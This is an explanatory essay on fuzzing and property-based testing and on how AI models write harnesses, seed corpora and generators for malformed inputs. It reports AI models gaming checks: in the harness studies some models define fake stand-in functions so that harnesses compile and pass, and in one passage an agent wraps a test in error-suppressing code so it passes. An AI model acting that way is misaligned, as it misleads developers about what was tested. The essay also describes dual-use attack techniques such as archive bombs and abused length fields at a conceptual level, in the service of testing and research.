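# Should AI Assistants Help Generate Malformed and Adversarial Inputs for Software Testing?

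## How software is tested with malformed inputs

A developer who maintains a small library for reading image files might ask an AI assistant for thirty damaged images designed to make the library fail, including one with a truncated header, one with a width of zero, and one whose length field specifies more data than the file contains. She wants to check that the library rejects each one with an error message instead of crashing. An attacker who wanted to crash other people's copies of the library could send an identical request.

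Testers create malformed inputs, which are files, values or messages that break the rules of their format, to see how a program handles them. An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen because it is likely to cause a failure. Programs constantly receive broken input from interrupted downloads, faulty senders and attackers, and a program that mishandles it may crash, hang or overwrite memory it should not touch. Nobody can list by hand every way a file can go wrong, so testers generate inputs by machine. Fuzzing means running a program automatically on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. Property-based testing means stating a rule the code must always satisfy and generating inputs to try to break it.

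### Random characters on a phone line

Barton Miller set fuzzing as a project for his graduate operating systems class in autumn 1988, according to the University of Wisconsin page that hosts the original assignment. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) trace the idea in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a dial-up line. Noise on the line put stray characters into his commands, and those crashed basic system programs.

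Three researchers wrote a program called fuzz that prints random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard utilities (editors, compilers, mail programs) on seven versions of UNIX. On one of the seven, they tested only a command shell. Depending on the version, between 24 and 33 per cent of the utilities crashed or hung. The researchers deliberately counted only crashes and endless loops as failures, not incorrect output.

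One of the most common causes of failure was code that copied characters into a fixed-size array without checking for the end of the array. Miller and colleagues crashed two utilities, ftp and telnet, through a library routine with this weakness, and the Internet worm of 1988 had used the same routine as one of its main ways into other machines. Testers and attackers were therefore finding the same faults from the beginning. The faults persisted as systems matured. *Fuzz MacOS*, a later study from the same group, found that only 7 per cent of command-line utilities crashed, but 22 of 30 graphical programs crashed or hung.

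### The fuzzing loop

Current fuzzers are effective mostly because they can identify which inputs are more promising than others, which Miller's fuzz could not do with its random strings.

Before the first run, somebody has to write a fuzz harness, a small program that passes generated inputs to the code under test. With LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer that ships with the Clang compiler, the harness is one function that receives an array of bytes and passes them to the library. It has to handle any input, including empty, huge or malformed input, run fast, and behave the same way every time it gets the same bytes. Bazalii and Fleischer (2025) warn in *Orion* that a poor harness misuses the library and produces spurious crashes, which hide the real ones.

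The tester also collects a seed corpus, the starting set of sample inputs that the fuzzer alters. LLVM suggests a variety of small PNG, JPG and GIF files for a graphics library. The choice of seeds affects how many bugs the fuzzer finds. In *SeedAIchemy*, Wen, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) ran the fuzzer AFL++ for 24 hours on nine widely used pieces of software with known bugs. It triggered about 20 of the bugs on average when it started from a single sample file, and about 35 when it started from a corpus that experts had assembled by hand.

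AFL++ then automatically picks a seed and makes from 16 to many thousands of altered copies of it. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025) lists the 32 kinds of alteration, or mutation, that AFL++ uses, such as flipping a random bit, adding a small number to a byte, deleting a block, or pasting in a block from another seed. AFL++ applies 2 to 16 randomly chosen mutations to each copy. The order of the mutations also matters. When Kitsios and colleagues made the choice of each mutation depend on the one before it, their fuzzer covered the most code on 10 of 13 test programs.

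The harness then runs each copy while the fuzzer records which parts of the program the copy reached, a technique called coverage feedback. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old design document for the original AFL, describes the mechanism. The compiler adds a few instructions at every branch, and these raise a counter in a 64-kilobyte table each time the program jumps from one block of code to another. If an input causes a jump that no earlier input caused, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and mutates it further. It does the same if the count for a jump moves into a new range, for example from one pass to two, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 makes no difference. The fuzzer discards all other inputs.

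*Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) points out that black-box fuzzing, the older kind, observes only crashes. It therefore misses inputs that get halfway to a fault. The AFL document includes a comparison on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to text files. The starting file reached 156 blocks of code. Over a comparable number of cycles, blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks and AFL with its feedback reached 1,765.

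Crashes are also an unreliable sign of a bug, because a program can write a few bytes past the end of an array and fail much later or never. Testers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and reports an error when it misuses memory or behaves in an undefined way. LLVM's AddressSanitizer catches, among other errors, access outside the bounds of an array and use of memory that the program has already released. It typically makes the program run at half speed, a modest slowdown given what it finds. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012) reported in *AddressSanitizer* that the tool had found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser.

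Testing with malformed inputs usually produces more crashing files than there are faults. Bazalii and Fleischer give the example of one missing line after a program releases some memory. This mistake can show up as two different errors, and the program may crash some way from the missing line. To sort the crashing files, AFL treats a crash as new if the program took a jump that it took in no earlier crash, or skipped one that it took in all earlier crashes.

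Testers then shrink the file that caused the crash. AFL's tool for this blanks out or deletes pieces of the file, keeping each change if the program still crashes, until little remains except the bytes that cause the crash. Google's *ClusterFuzz*, the system behind the open-source fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz, removes duplicates and files bug reports automatically. A typical report includes both the original crashing file and a smaller one that causes the same crash, according to Chromium's *Reproducing libFuzzer and AFL crashes*. Google's *Fixing a bug* explains that ClusterFuzz re-runs the crashing file once a day until the fault is gone. The developer can then keep the small file as a regression test, which stays in the project to check that the fault has not returned.

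Bazalii and Fleischer regard only the running phase of this process as substantially automated. Skilled people had to choose what to test, write harnesses, gather seeds and trace crashes to their causes, and developers have begun to give these jobs to AI models.

### A four-byte marker

A toy parser shows how much the feedback and the seeds help. Many file formats begin with a fixed marker, such as the letters RIFF in WAVE audio files, the running example in *Smart Greybox Fuzzing* (2018). The toy parser reads the first four bytes of a file and rejects the file if they differ from the marker TOY1, so all the code worth testing runs only when they match.

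Four bytes have 256⁴ = 4,294,967,296 possible combinations, only one of which passes the check. Random guessing therefore takes about 4.3 billion tries on average, or some 50 days at 1,000 runs a second. A black-box fuzzer then discards the file that passes, because it didn't cause a crash.

Now suppose the fuzzer has coverage feedback, and the parser compares the marker one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The parser gets slightly further with a file that starts with T, so the fuzzer keeps that file. Suppose also that the fuzzer always works on the file it kept last, and on each run replaces one of the four bytes, picked at random, with a random value. Its chance of getting the next byte right is 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. Because it finds the bytes in sequence, the waits add up, whereas the odds would multiply if it had to guess all four together. Finding all four takes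 about 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 runs, or roughly four seconds.

With a valid seed, the fuzzer doesn't need even the four seconds, because the marker is there from the first run. It only has to avoid corrupting the marker too often. If the seed is 100 bytes long and each copy has one random byte changed, 96 in 100 copies keep the marker intact and reach the code that runs after the marker check.

Real fuzzers spread their effort over many seeds and mutations, so actual counts differ from this arithmetic, but the effect also appears in practice. LLVM's manual for libFuzzer has a toy harness that crashes on the three characters "HI!", which it checks one by one. Guessing all three bytes blindly would take 16.8 million tries on average. Starting with no seeds, libFuzzer reached new code at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and triggered the crash soon after run 1,832. In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air*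 (2014), AFL's creator, Michał Zalewski, describes giving the fuzzer one text file containing the word "hello" and using it to test a program that expects JPEG images. AFL found the first byte of the JPEG header within about a millisecond and the second soon after. It produced its first valid image, a blank grey strip, after about six hours on an eight-core machine.

This method fails when the program compares all four bytes in one step, because a marker with three correct bytes then produces the same result as one with none. *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) reports that AFL spent 12 hours and about 311 million inputs on a small function without finding the one value, out of 2³², that led to one of its five paths. Random guessing would have had about a 7 per cent chance of finding it in that many tries. Some fuzzers now split a long comparison into single-byte ones, so they can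 again find the marker one byte at a time. Others work out which bytes the comparison requires, as *ROSA* (2025) describes. libFuzzer tracks comparisons by default. A tester can also supply a dictionary, which is a list of strings, such as RIFF, for the fuzzer to insert into inputs.

Checksums are harder to get past, since any change to the data makes the stored sum wrong. LLVM recommends building a special version of the program with such checks switched off. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists rules that link several messages or distant parts of a file among the places where automatic fuzzers still get stuck. A person who understands the format can often write one input that gets past the obstacle.

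### Property-based testing

A fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss wrong answers from a program that keeps running. To catch those, the tester has to define what a right answer is. Property-based testing lets the tester do this without working out the answer for each input.

Take a pair of functions, one that writes a list of strings as a single line with commas between them, and one that reads the line back by splitting it at the commas. The round-trip rule is that decoding an encoded value returns the original:

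decode(encode(x)) = x, for every non-empty list of strings x.

This rule is the property, and the generator is code that produces random lists to test it. Eventually it produces a list like ["q,7f", "Lee", "x"]. The encoder writes q,7f,Lee,x and the decoder reads back four strings instead of three, so the property fails even though nothing crashes. The tool then shrinks the failing case by dropping strings and shortening the rest, keeping each smaller version that still breaks the rule. It ends with [","], a list holding one comma, which comes back as two empty strings. This smaller case makes it easy to see that the encoder doesn't mark commas that belong to the data.

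*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) gave the method its familiar form in a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes each property as an ordinary function, and the tool tries it on 100 random cases. One of the paper's first examples, which closely resembles the round trip, is that reversing a list twice must give back the same list. Andy Gill, an early user, added shrinking, which looks for smaller failing values, because the ones the tool found were sometimes too large to understand. Programmers have since rebuilt the tool for around 40 languages, according to a 2020 reading note on *QuickCheck*.

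Claessen and Hughes say the main danger is a "false sense of security". They tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, and it passed all 100 tests. But random lists are seldom sorted unless they are very short, and the tool discards the unsorted ones. In one run, 43 per cent of the tests inserted into an empty list, and in another, only 19 of the 100 lists had more than one element. They fixed this by writing a generator that produces sorted lists directly. For this reason, much of the skill in property-based testing is in writing generators, and a request for help with one is often a request for stranger values than the default would give.

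Fuzzing looks for any bytes that make a program crash or misuse memory, while property-based testing looks for values, often well-formed ones, on which the program breaks a rule its author has stated. libFuzzer runs indefinitely unless it finds a bug or someone sets a limit, and a campaign may run to many millions of inputs. QuickCheck's 100 cases are few enough to repeat after every change to the code. The typical users also differ. Bazalii and Fleischer describe analysts who pick out the interfaces an attacker could reach, whereas Claessen and Hughes had in mind the programmer who wrote the function, with the properties next to it in the same file. The two methods overlap, since a developer can put a round-trip check inside a fuzz harness and have the program stop whenever the check fails.

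### What a tester may ask for

People ask for three kinds of help with this testing: a program that generates inputs, a set of inputs, or a single input that triggers a known fault. These differ mainly in how much the answer reveals about a specific weakness in a specific program.

A program that generates test inputs may be a fuzz harness, a custom mutation, a QuickCheck generator, or a simple generator of random characters like Miller's. Someone can write it without knowing of any fault in the target, and its code contains no information about one. It reveals faults only when someone runs it, and it runs just as well on a copy of someone else's software.

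The thirty damaged images from the opening example, a seed corpus, and a list of awkward dates for a booking form are all sets of inputs. Each set is based on guesses about where programs of that type tend to go wrong, and many of those guesses won't reveal a bug. Security experts who build a seed corpus by hand often also include files that have triggered bugs in the past, as Wen and colleagues note, and public bug trackers contain many such files.

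A crash-triggering input is a single input that reproduces a known fault; security reports often call it a proof of concept. Developers need it to see the fault happen, check the repair, and keep as a regression test. In their original study, after random testing crashed a UNIX command shell with a short string, Miller and colleagues traced the cause and wrote by hand a second string that made most versions of the shell hang. Such an input does much less than an exploit, which uses a fault to achieve something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine. But it identifies a specific fault and will crash every unpatched copy of the program.

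## What AI assistants add to fuzzing and property-based testing

AI models can now write harnesses and generators, gather seeds, and work out which rules a program should obey. Mistakes that stop a model's code from compiling are easy to spot. Other code compiles and looks reasonable but tests nothing, or reports faults the program doesn't have, and testers find this out only by running the code or reading it closely.

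### Writing harnesses

To write a harness, a model needs at least the declaration of the function under test, which gives the function's name and argument types. The model has to work out from the declaration how to turn the fuzzer's bytes into suitable arguments.

In 2023, Google's OSS-Fuzz team tried using a language model to write fuzzing harnesses. A tool called Fuzz Introspector finds code that a project's existing harnesses barely reach, and a second program builds a prompt from that code and some project details, then runs the harness the model returns (Google, 2023). According to SecurityWeek, the first harnesses did not compile, but the trial projects began to gain coverage after several rounds of prompt revisions. Coverage of tinyxml2, an XML parser, rose from 38 to 69 per cent without human help. Google's engineers estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to do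 the same.

Google released the system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, in January 2024. By that November, Google (2024) counted coverage gains in 272 C and C++ projects, up from 160, and more than 370,000 newly covered lines of code. The new harnesses had also exposed 26 bugs, including one in the encryption library OpenSSL. SC Media reports Google's view that nobody could have found these bugs without the harnesses, although a person could have written the same harnesses and nobody had. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, also credit AI models with making harnesses less work for maintainers, but add that maintainers still have to look after the harnesses and fix the bugs the fuzzer finds.

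*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail, which Google's totals don't show. It tested four models on 85 functions from 29 open-source C projects, giving each model three attempts per function. The model writes a harness, the compiler builds it, and any error messages go back to the model for another try. A harness passes if it calls the target function, runs for a minute without crashing and increases coverage.

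Given little more than each function's declaration, the models produced passing harnesses for 56 to 61 of the 85 functions. Many of these were worthless because they never tested the library. When a model couldn't call the real function correctly, it sometimes wrote a stand-in with the same name and called that instead, which still compiled. GPT-5-Mini did this in 10 of its 56 passing harnesses, and DeepSeek V3.2 in 24 of 61.

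Showing the model where the project itself calls the function helped. GPT-5-Mini then passed on 70 functions with only 5 fakes, although DeepSeek V3.2 still faked 23 of 70. Yang and colleagues also added a check that rejects any harness that defines the target function itself. With this check and no extra context, GPT-5-Mini produced 49 real harnesses instead of 46, because each rejection made it try again. All four models date from 2025 and two are small and cheap, so the best models of late 2026 may well invent fewer functions.

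Yang and colleagues then built an improved system, HarnessAgent, which lets the model look up definitions and usage examples and separates errors in the harness from errors in the project's build settings. On 243 new functions, it succeeded within three attempts for 88 per cent of the C functions and 81 per cent of the C++ functions, while OSS-Fuzz-Gen succeeded for about 55 per cent of each. During an hour of fuzzing, 75 per cent of HarnessAgent's harnesses increased coverage of the target function, and 12.5 per cent never reached it. A successful harness cost about 22 cents in model fees, compared with 6 cents for OSS-Fuzz-Gen.

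HarnessAgent's crash results were less impressive. It wrote 1,854 harnesses for 11 widely used projects, and an hour of fuzzing on each exposed 15 real bugs and 43 false ones. In libpcap, which captures network traffic, the harnesses caused all nine crashes. Typically, a harness causes a false crash by breaking an undocumented rule of the library. For example, it might release a block of memory that the library still owns. When the library next uses the block, the sanitizer reports a memory fault that no real program would cause. *FalseCrashReducer* (2025) describes the same problem with OSS-Fuzz-Gen, especially for functions that need highly structured input. A maintainer who received HarnessAgent's crashes unsorted would find a real bug in about one of every four.

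Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking More, Harnessing Better*, blame many bad harnesses on asking a model to write the whole program at once. For example, a good harness for j40, a library that reads JPEG XL images, calls seven functions in sequence to open the image, step through its frames, read the pixels and release the memory. OSS-Fuzz-Gen's harness used only two unrelated functions. Another tool's harness loaded the input from memory, then wrote it to a file and loaded it again, which slows the fuzzer down. Zhang and colleagues' system, SynapseFlow, first traces which functions pass data to one another. The model then writes the harness in four stages and goes back when a stage fails. On 25 C projects, SynapseFlow covered 3.07 times as many branches as OSS-Fuzz-Gen and found seven previously unreported bugs.

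Yang and colleagues describe no refusals among their models' failures, even though the models wrote harnesses for code that attackers also probe, such as the message parser of the DNS server BIND. The failure totals could still include a few refusals, because a refusal would have counted as a failed attempt.

### Collecting and writing seeds

A model can find existing files to use as seeds or write new ones. SeedAIchemy, a tool built by Wen and colleagues, finds existing files. The user gives a file extension, and a model writes search queries meant to find varied files, such as "PNG with a visible watermark". The tool runs the queries on GitHub, Google and two public bug trackers. It also searches a large archive of web pages without using a model. It then discards files over one megabyte and keeps a small subset that covers the same code as all the remaining files. Because this step removes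 files that add no coverage, a poor query does little harm. The model fees are about six cents per corpus.

Wen and colleagues compared SeedAIchemy's corpus with three others, including the single sample file and the hand-made corpus, in 24-hour AFL++ runs, each repeated ten times. The runs used Magma, a benchmark that puts known bugs back into real software such as libpng, OpenSSL, PHP and SQLite. In the averages below, a run "reaches" a bug when it executes the faulty lines and "triggers" it when it also meets the conditions that make the fault appear.

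| Starting corpus | Bugs reached | Bugs triggered | Coverage (hand-made corpus = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample file | 44.5 | 19.9 | 0.68 |
| Files from model-written scripts (G²FUZZ) | 55.8 | 25.1 | 0.76 |
| Files found by SeedAIchemy | 75.9 | 33.9 | 0.91 |
| Corpus that experts made by hand | 76.7 | 35.3 | 1.00 |

SeedAIchemy nearly matched the experts' hand-made corpus, and the files it found did much better than those from G²FUZZ, an older tool that has a model write a Python script to generate files. The found files probably did better because real files contain oddities that a model leaves out. SeedAIchemy fell clearly behind the hand-made corpus only on OpenSSL and the XML library libxml2. The OpenSSL tests take raw binary data, which has no file extension to search for.

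Because the bug-tracker search downloads attachments from old bug reports, a developer who asks an assistant for an ordinary seed corpus may also get a number of inputs that once triggered crashes, most of them presumably for bugs that have since been fixed.

*SDLLMFuzz* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write the seed files itself. The model receives a description of the file format and some sample files, and returns new files that keep the format's structure but vary the content. The fuzzer AFL++ then mutates these files and runs the program on them. When the program crashes, a debugger records where it stopped, which functions were active and what memory it was accessing. The system adds a summary of this to the next prompt so the model can aim later seeds at deeper parts of the program.

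Zou and colleagues also used Magma, on targets including libxml2, libpng and the audio library libsndfile. They compared SDLLMFuzz with plain AFL++ and with AFL++ running on model-written seeds without the crash summaries. They report that SDLLMFuzz triggered more bugs than both after 24 and 48 hours, and triggered most of them sooner. Removing the model's seeds hurt the results more than removing the crash summaries. This evidence is weaker than the SeedAIchemy study's because the paper shows its bug counts only in charts and lists coverage as a measure without stating any coverage totals in the text. Its description of the benchmark also contains a stray citation tag from a chatbot.

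Both systems measure a seed's value by running it. *FuzzWise* (Dhulipala, Rong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a second model to predict which lines each new input would execute. If the prediction shows no newly covered lines, the first model writes a different input. This produced 42 per cent fewer test cases and about 11 per cent more coverage than existing ways of building a corpus. In one example, three inputs covered the whole program and exposed an array error that a fuzzer's 46 inputs had missed. But that program is only about twenty lines long, and predicting a path through an image library would be much harder.

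### Writing generators for structured input

Randomly changing bytes is a poor way to test a compiler, because almost every change breaks the grammar of the source code and the compiler immediately rejects the file. The tester needs valid programs with unusual content. TitanFuzz (2023) used a language model to write and vary short programs that call deep-learning libraries. Fuzz4All (2024) extended the idea to several programming languages by condensing material from the user into prompts, and ChatAFL applied it to network messages.

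A model writes good test programs only if it knows the programming language. Huang, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *LLMs are All You Need?*, tested Mojo, a new language for AI work, and found that models produced Mojo code that looked right but was often wrong. They trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, on about 300 bug reports and 1,500 samples of Mojo syntax and documentation, then filtered out its poor test programs before running them. The remaining programs exposed 13 previously unknown bugs in Mojo, and its developers have fixed nine.

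Property-based testing needs a more selective kind of generator. Hypothesis, the standard tool for Python, tries 200 examples in the benchmark discussed below. Suppose a fault appears only for one random value in 10,000. The chance that 200 examples include such a value is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02, or 2 per cent.

If a better generator produces such a value once in 20 tries, the chance of getting at least one in 200 tries becomes 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, which is above 99.99 per cent. Writing that generator requires reading the documentation closely enough to know which values to favour.

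*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures that skill with 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. The libraries' own tests miss these bugs, and ordinary random values almost never trigger them. Half appear only when several conditions hold at once, and another quarter depend on how several calls work together. The model sees the documentation but no description of the bug. Its test counts only if it fails on the faulty version and passes once that bug alone is fixed.

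Nine models found between 42 and 83 per cent of the bugs when the prompt told them to use Hypothesis. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81 per cent, but it stopped after exposing a single bug when given an open-ended prompt that asked for a failing test. Nearly all of its improvement came from the instructions to use Hypothesis and to test everything in the documentation, so a tester who writes a vague prompt may get far fewer bugs than the model can find. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) later ran the newer Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark with two more elaborate prompts, and it found 85 and 88 per cent.

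### Inferring properties from code and documentation

In PBT-Bench, the researchers planted the bugs and knew the rules that would expose them. For real software, someone has to propose the rules, which programmers find the hardest part of property-based testing. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used Claude Opus 4.1, running in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to propose them.

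The agent starts with the name of a module, file or function. It reads the code, the documentation and the places that call the code, and proposes properties that the code is meant to have. Then it writes Hypothesis tests and runs them. If a test fails, the agent has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. It also has to check that passing tests aren't trivial. One target was a function in an Amazon toolkit that splits a dictionary into chunks. The agent tested the round-trip property that joining the chunks gives back the original dictionary. The test failed because the function returned the first chunk over and over.

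Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 100 popular Python packages and got 984 bug reports. The model scored all the reports, and the researchers set aside the lowest-scoring fifth and reviewed 50 drawn at random from the rest. Of these, 56 per cent described valid bugs and 32 per cent described bugs worth reporting. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports could be anywhere from 42 to 70 per cent. Reports that the model scored highly were more likely to be valid. Under a revised scoring scheme, 18 of the 21 reports with the top score were valid.

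The researchers reported five bugs to the packages' maintainers, who accepted fixes for three. One of those bugs was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution that has only positive values. A fourth fix was still pending when the paper appeared. The fifth report was mistaken because the agent had assumed that a function for the date of Easter must always return a Sunday. The maintainers replied that the non-Sunday dates were intended and came from differences between calendar systems. An agent that infers a rule from a function's name can't tell a bug from an undocumented but deliberate exception.

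*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later account by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes the checking in more detail. One test passed at first because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed every error. On review, the agent noticed this, removed the wrapper and found a bug. Claude's proposed fix for the NumPy bug was wrong, so the researchers worked out a correct one. In a second round, they paid three experts to review the most serious reports, which took an average of an hour per bug, and dropped any bug that one of them doubted. The agent's reports had cost $5.56 each in the first round, so checking a bug this carefully costs far more than having the agent report it.

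The Hypothesis project has since released a version of the agent as a Claude Code command. Maaz and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use such an agent to look for vulnerabilities.

An agent that takes its rules from the code may also treat a bug as the intended behaviour. Shukla and colleagues studied this in 25 applications that AI agents had written from requirements documents. One testing agent saw only the code, while the other had to write down its rules from the requirements before opening the code. In a chat application, the requirements allowed members with a certain permission to remove others of equal rank. The program contained two copies of this rule, one of them wrong, and both agents noticed the mismatch. The agent that saw only the code proposed changing the correct copy to match the wrong one.

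The agents found 169 candidate bugs. Of these, 70 were found by both agents, 56 only by the agent with the requirements, and 43 only by the agent that read the code. Another copy of Claude Opus 5 judged which failures were real, and a human check of 25 failures found no disagreement with its judgements. Malformed or out-of-range input accounted for about half of the bugs that only the code-reading agent found, and 16 per cent of those that only the agent with the requirements found. In an online shop, for instance, a malformed quantity crashed the cart. Requirements documents seldom describe what should happen to broken input, so a tester who wants malformed inputs probably has to let the model read the code.

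### Reading code instead of fuzzing it

If a model can find a program's faults by reading it, testers may no longer need to generate millions of inputs. The argument is strongest for logic bugs, which produce wrong results without a crash and which fuzzers tend to miss.

*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, a system that starts from a known bug. An AI agent works out what caused the bug, looks for other places where programmers could have made the same mistake, and writes and runs a small program to test each suspicion. In about a month on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, AFuzz found 40 bugs, three of them duplicates. Four earned a total of $35,000 in rewards. Starting from the same known V8 bugs, AFuzz also found 19 bugs, including one duplicate, in the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Safari.

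One of the V8 discoveries shows how reading helps. Google's bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, had already found a mistake in one of V8's compilers, and AFuzz found the same kind of mistake in another. The input that triggered the old bug was written in JavaScript, but the new bug needed WebAssembly, another language that browsers run. A fuzzer that kept altering the JavaScript input would have had almost no chance of producing the WebAssembly one.

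However, Park and Yun's method is expensive, and their budget covered only about 750 of the 3,146 old bugs they had collected. The method also needs a public record of past bugs, which closed-source software doesn't have. *OverrideFuzz* (2026), which presents a new fuzzer for script interpreters, concedes that the machine time for this kind of fuzzing becomes harder to justify as models get better at reading large C programs, but it still proposes using both. A fuzzer can try candidate inputs with far less computation than a model can, and the model can be reserved for judgements that require understanding the code.

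*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system that combines AI models with coverage-guided fuzzing. The models mark suspicious points in the code, and fuzzing helps to test them. The system detected 36 of 40 bugs in a benchmark and found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects that OSS-Fuzz already covers. Maintainers have confirmed 26 of the 41. Earlier fuzzing had missed these vulnerabilities, which suggests that having models read the code helps, but *FuzzingBrain V2* also argues that a model working alone has too many possibilities to search.

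There is also evidence that ordinary fuzzing still finds new faults with better harnesses. In *MASFuzzer*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a model to write harnesses for 12 heavily tested libraries and gave the most promising harnesses more running time. They found 16 previously unknown bugs, 14 of which developers confirmed. One bug appeared only when the harness read a document, copied it and converted the copy, in that order. Three earlier systems with model-written harnesses had missed it.

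Models can steer the fuzzer as well. In *AIJon* (2026), a model adds source code annotations that define what the fuzzer treats as progress, which people previously had to write by hand. These annotations can also waste effort by sending the fuzzer back to code where it has already found a bug. In one 24-hour run, the fuzzer reached a known bug's location 4 million times before triggering the bug, and almost 64 million times by the end.

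This evidence suggests that reading code is replacing some of the fuzzing, especially for logic bugs, while fuzzing remains the more efficient way to try large numbers of inputs. This also changes what testers ask for. Unlike a harness, the program that AFuzz writes has to trigger a specific suspected fault, because otherwise its users couldn't tell a real bug from a misreading of the code.

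## Malformed files and protocol messages that resemble attacks

A malformed file has the same bytes, and the same effect on the program that reads it, whether a tester or an attacker wrote it. Automated defences often treat test data as hostile because nothing in the data records who made it or whose computer it was meant for. For example, a rule in the intrusion-detection system Snort, *PROTOCOL-SNMP PROTOS test-suite-req-app attempt*, is named after a set of test messages that Finnish researchers published in 2002. According to its description, the rule reports an attempt to attack a device. An administrator who ran the tests on her own router would presumably trigger it too.

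### Small inputs that overwhelm a parser

Many formats give the length of a piece of data just before the data itself. If the length field is 500 but only 20 bytes follow, a program should report an error, but one that doesn't check for the mismatch may read 480 bytes of unrelated memory or wait indefinitely for the rest. If the field is two billion, the program may try to reserve two gigabytes for data that never comes. Two members of the Finnish group reported in The Simple Times (2002), a network management newsletter, that length fields announcing 2 GB of data "caused havoc" in the software they tested. Testers usually try zero, the largest number the field can hold, and values just above and below the true length, as would an attacker looking for the same mistake.

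Nesting causes a different failure. Formats such as JSON and XML allow lists inside other lists, and a parser often handles each inner list by calling itself. Every call uses part of a fixed-size area of memory called the stack. If each level uses 200 bytes of an eight-megabyte stack, about 40,000 levels fill it and crash the program, and a file with that many levels can be smaller than a photograph.

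An archive bomb is a small compressed file that expands enormously. Compression replaces repetition with a short description of it, and the usual method in ZIP files can shrink a long run of identical bytes by a factor of about 1,000. A one-megabyte archive can therefore unpack to about a gigabyte, and nesting archives inside one another multiplies the effect. The best-known example, 42.zip, is 42 kilobytes and would fill about 4.5 petabytes if a program unpacked every layer. A mail server or virus scanner that unpacks everything before checking the size runs out of disk or memory.

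Developers guard against both deep nesting and archive bombs by setting a limit, and they need an input that slightly exceeds it to test whether the program stops. If the test sets the limit at 10 megabytes, an archive that expands to 11 megabytes exercises the same check as one that expands to a petabyte, without filling anyone's disk. Similarly, a nesting test needs a file only one level deeper than the program allows. Tests for memory faults can't be scaled down this way, because they have to trigger the fault to show it.

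### Test files and virus scanners

*Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006), from the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR), compares testing a virus scanner with a real virus to "setting fire to the dustbin in your office" to check the smoke detector. EICAR's members and other virus researchers regularly received requests for virus samples. Many came from ordinary users who wanted to check that they had installed their scanner correctly or to rehearse their company's response to an outbreak. The researchers could send real viruses to colleagues they trusted, but sending them to strangers was irresponsible.

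Two antivirus research bodies, EICAR and CARO, agreed on a harmless substitute for real viruses in scanner tests. The EICAR test file is a string of 68 printable characters that anyone can type into a text editor. It is also a working DOS program that only prints a one-line message. It contains no virus code, and scanners flag it because their makers have agreed to. Before the agreement, most vendors had their own test files, which other vendors' products did not detect.

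EICAR also offers the file inside a ZIP archive, and inside a ZIP archive within another, so that users can see how many layers their scanner opens. These nested files are the harmless counterpart of the archive bomb. A useful scanner has to look inside archives, but for safety it must limit how many layers it opens.

AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018), a paper from a standards body for anti-malware testing, describes the file as a utility for checking that security software is installed and active. It can't show how well a scanner recognises new malware, since every vendor recognises this file on purpose. Software testers couldn't adopt one standard malformed file in the same way, because each parser has its own bugs and a corpus is useful only if its files differ.

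Antivirus products can flag a program as malware even when it only writes a harmless file. A diary entry published by SANS, a security training organisation, describes EICARgen, a program that writes the harmless EICAR file to disk. It worked for years, until many antivirus products began to classify it as a dropper, which is malware that writes its payload to disk. Its author then changed it so that it does nothing unless the user adds an explicit command to write the file.

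The developers of the programming language Go went further and disguised some of their test files. Go's distribution includes sample programs and archives for its own tests, and some are broken on purpose. In 2019 Apple began to require an automated check, called notarization, for Mac software distributed outside its App Store. The check unpacks archives and rejects the whole distribution if it finds a program that breaks Apple's rules or an archive it can't unpack. Bonventre (2019) explains in *all*, a change to Go's code, that renaming the files wouldn't help because the check appears to go by their contents. He instead stored the offending files in base64, which encodes binary data as ordinary text. Go also has an internal package for tests that use obscured data (Go, 2019).

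The same thing happened in February 2025. Go's developers had added a tiny program, built with the 2021 version of the language, to test a tool that reads version information. The program did nothing, but security scanners reported it as having every known vulnerability of that version. A second test program, written in C, apparently triggered some virus scanners. The developers encoded both, and the note on their change cites "overzealous security scanners" as the reason (yosifkit, 2025, in *debug/buildinfo/testdata*).

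Go's files were harmless, and the encoding was a workaround with the reason written next to it. But anyone can use the same arrangement to hide something, as somebody did in the XZ Utils case.

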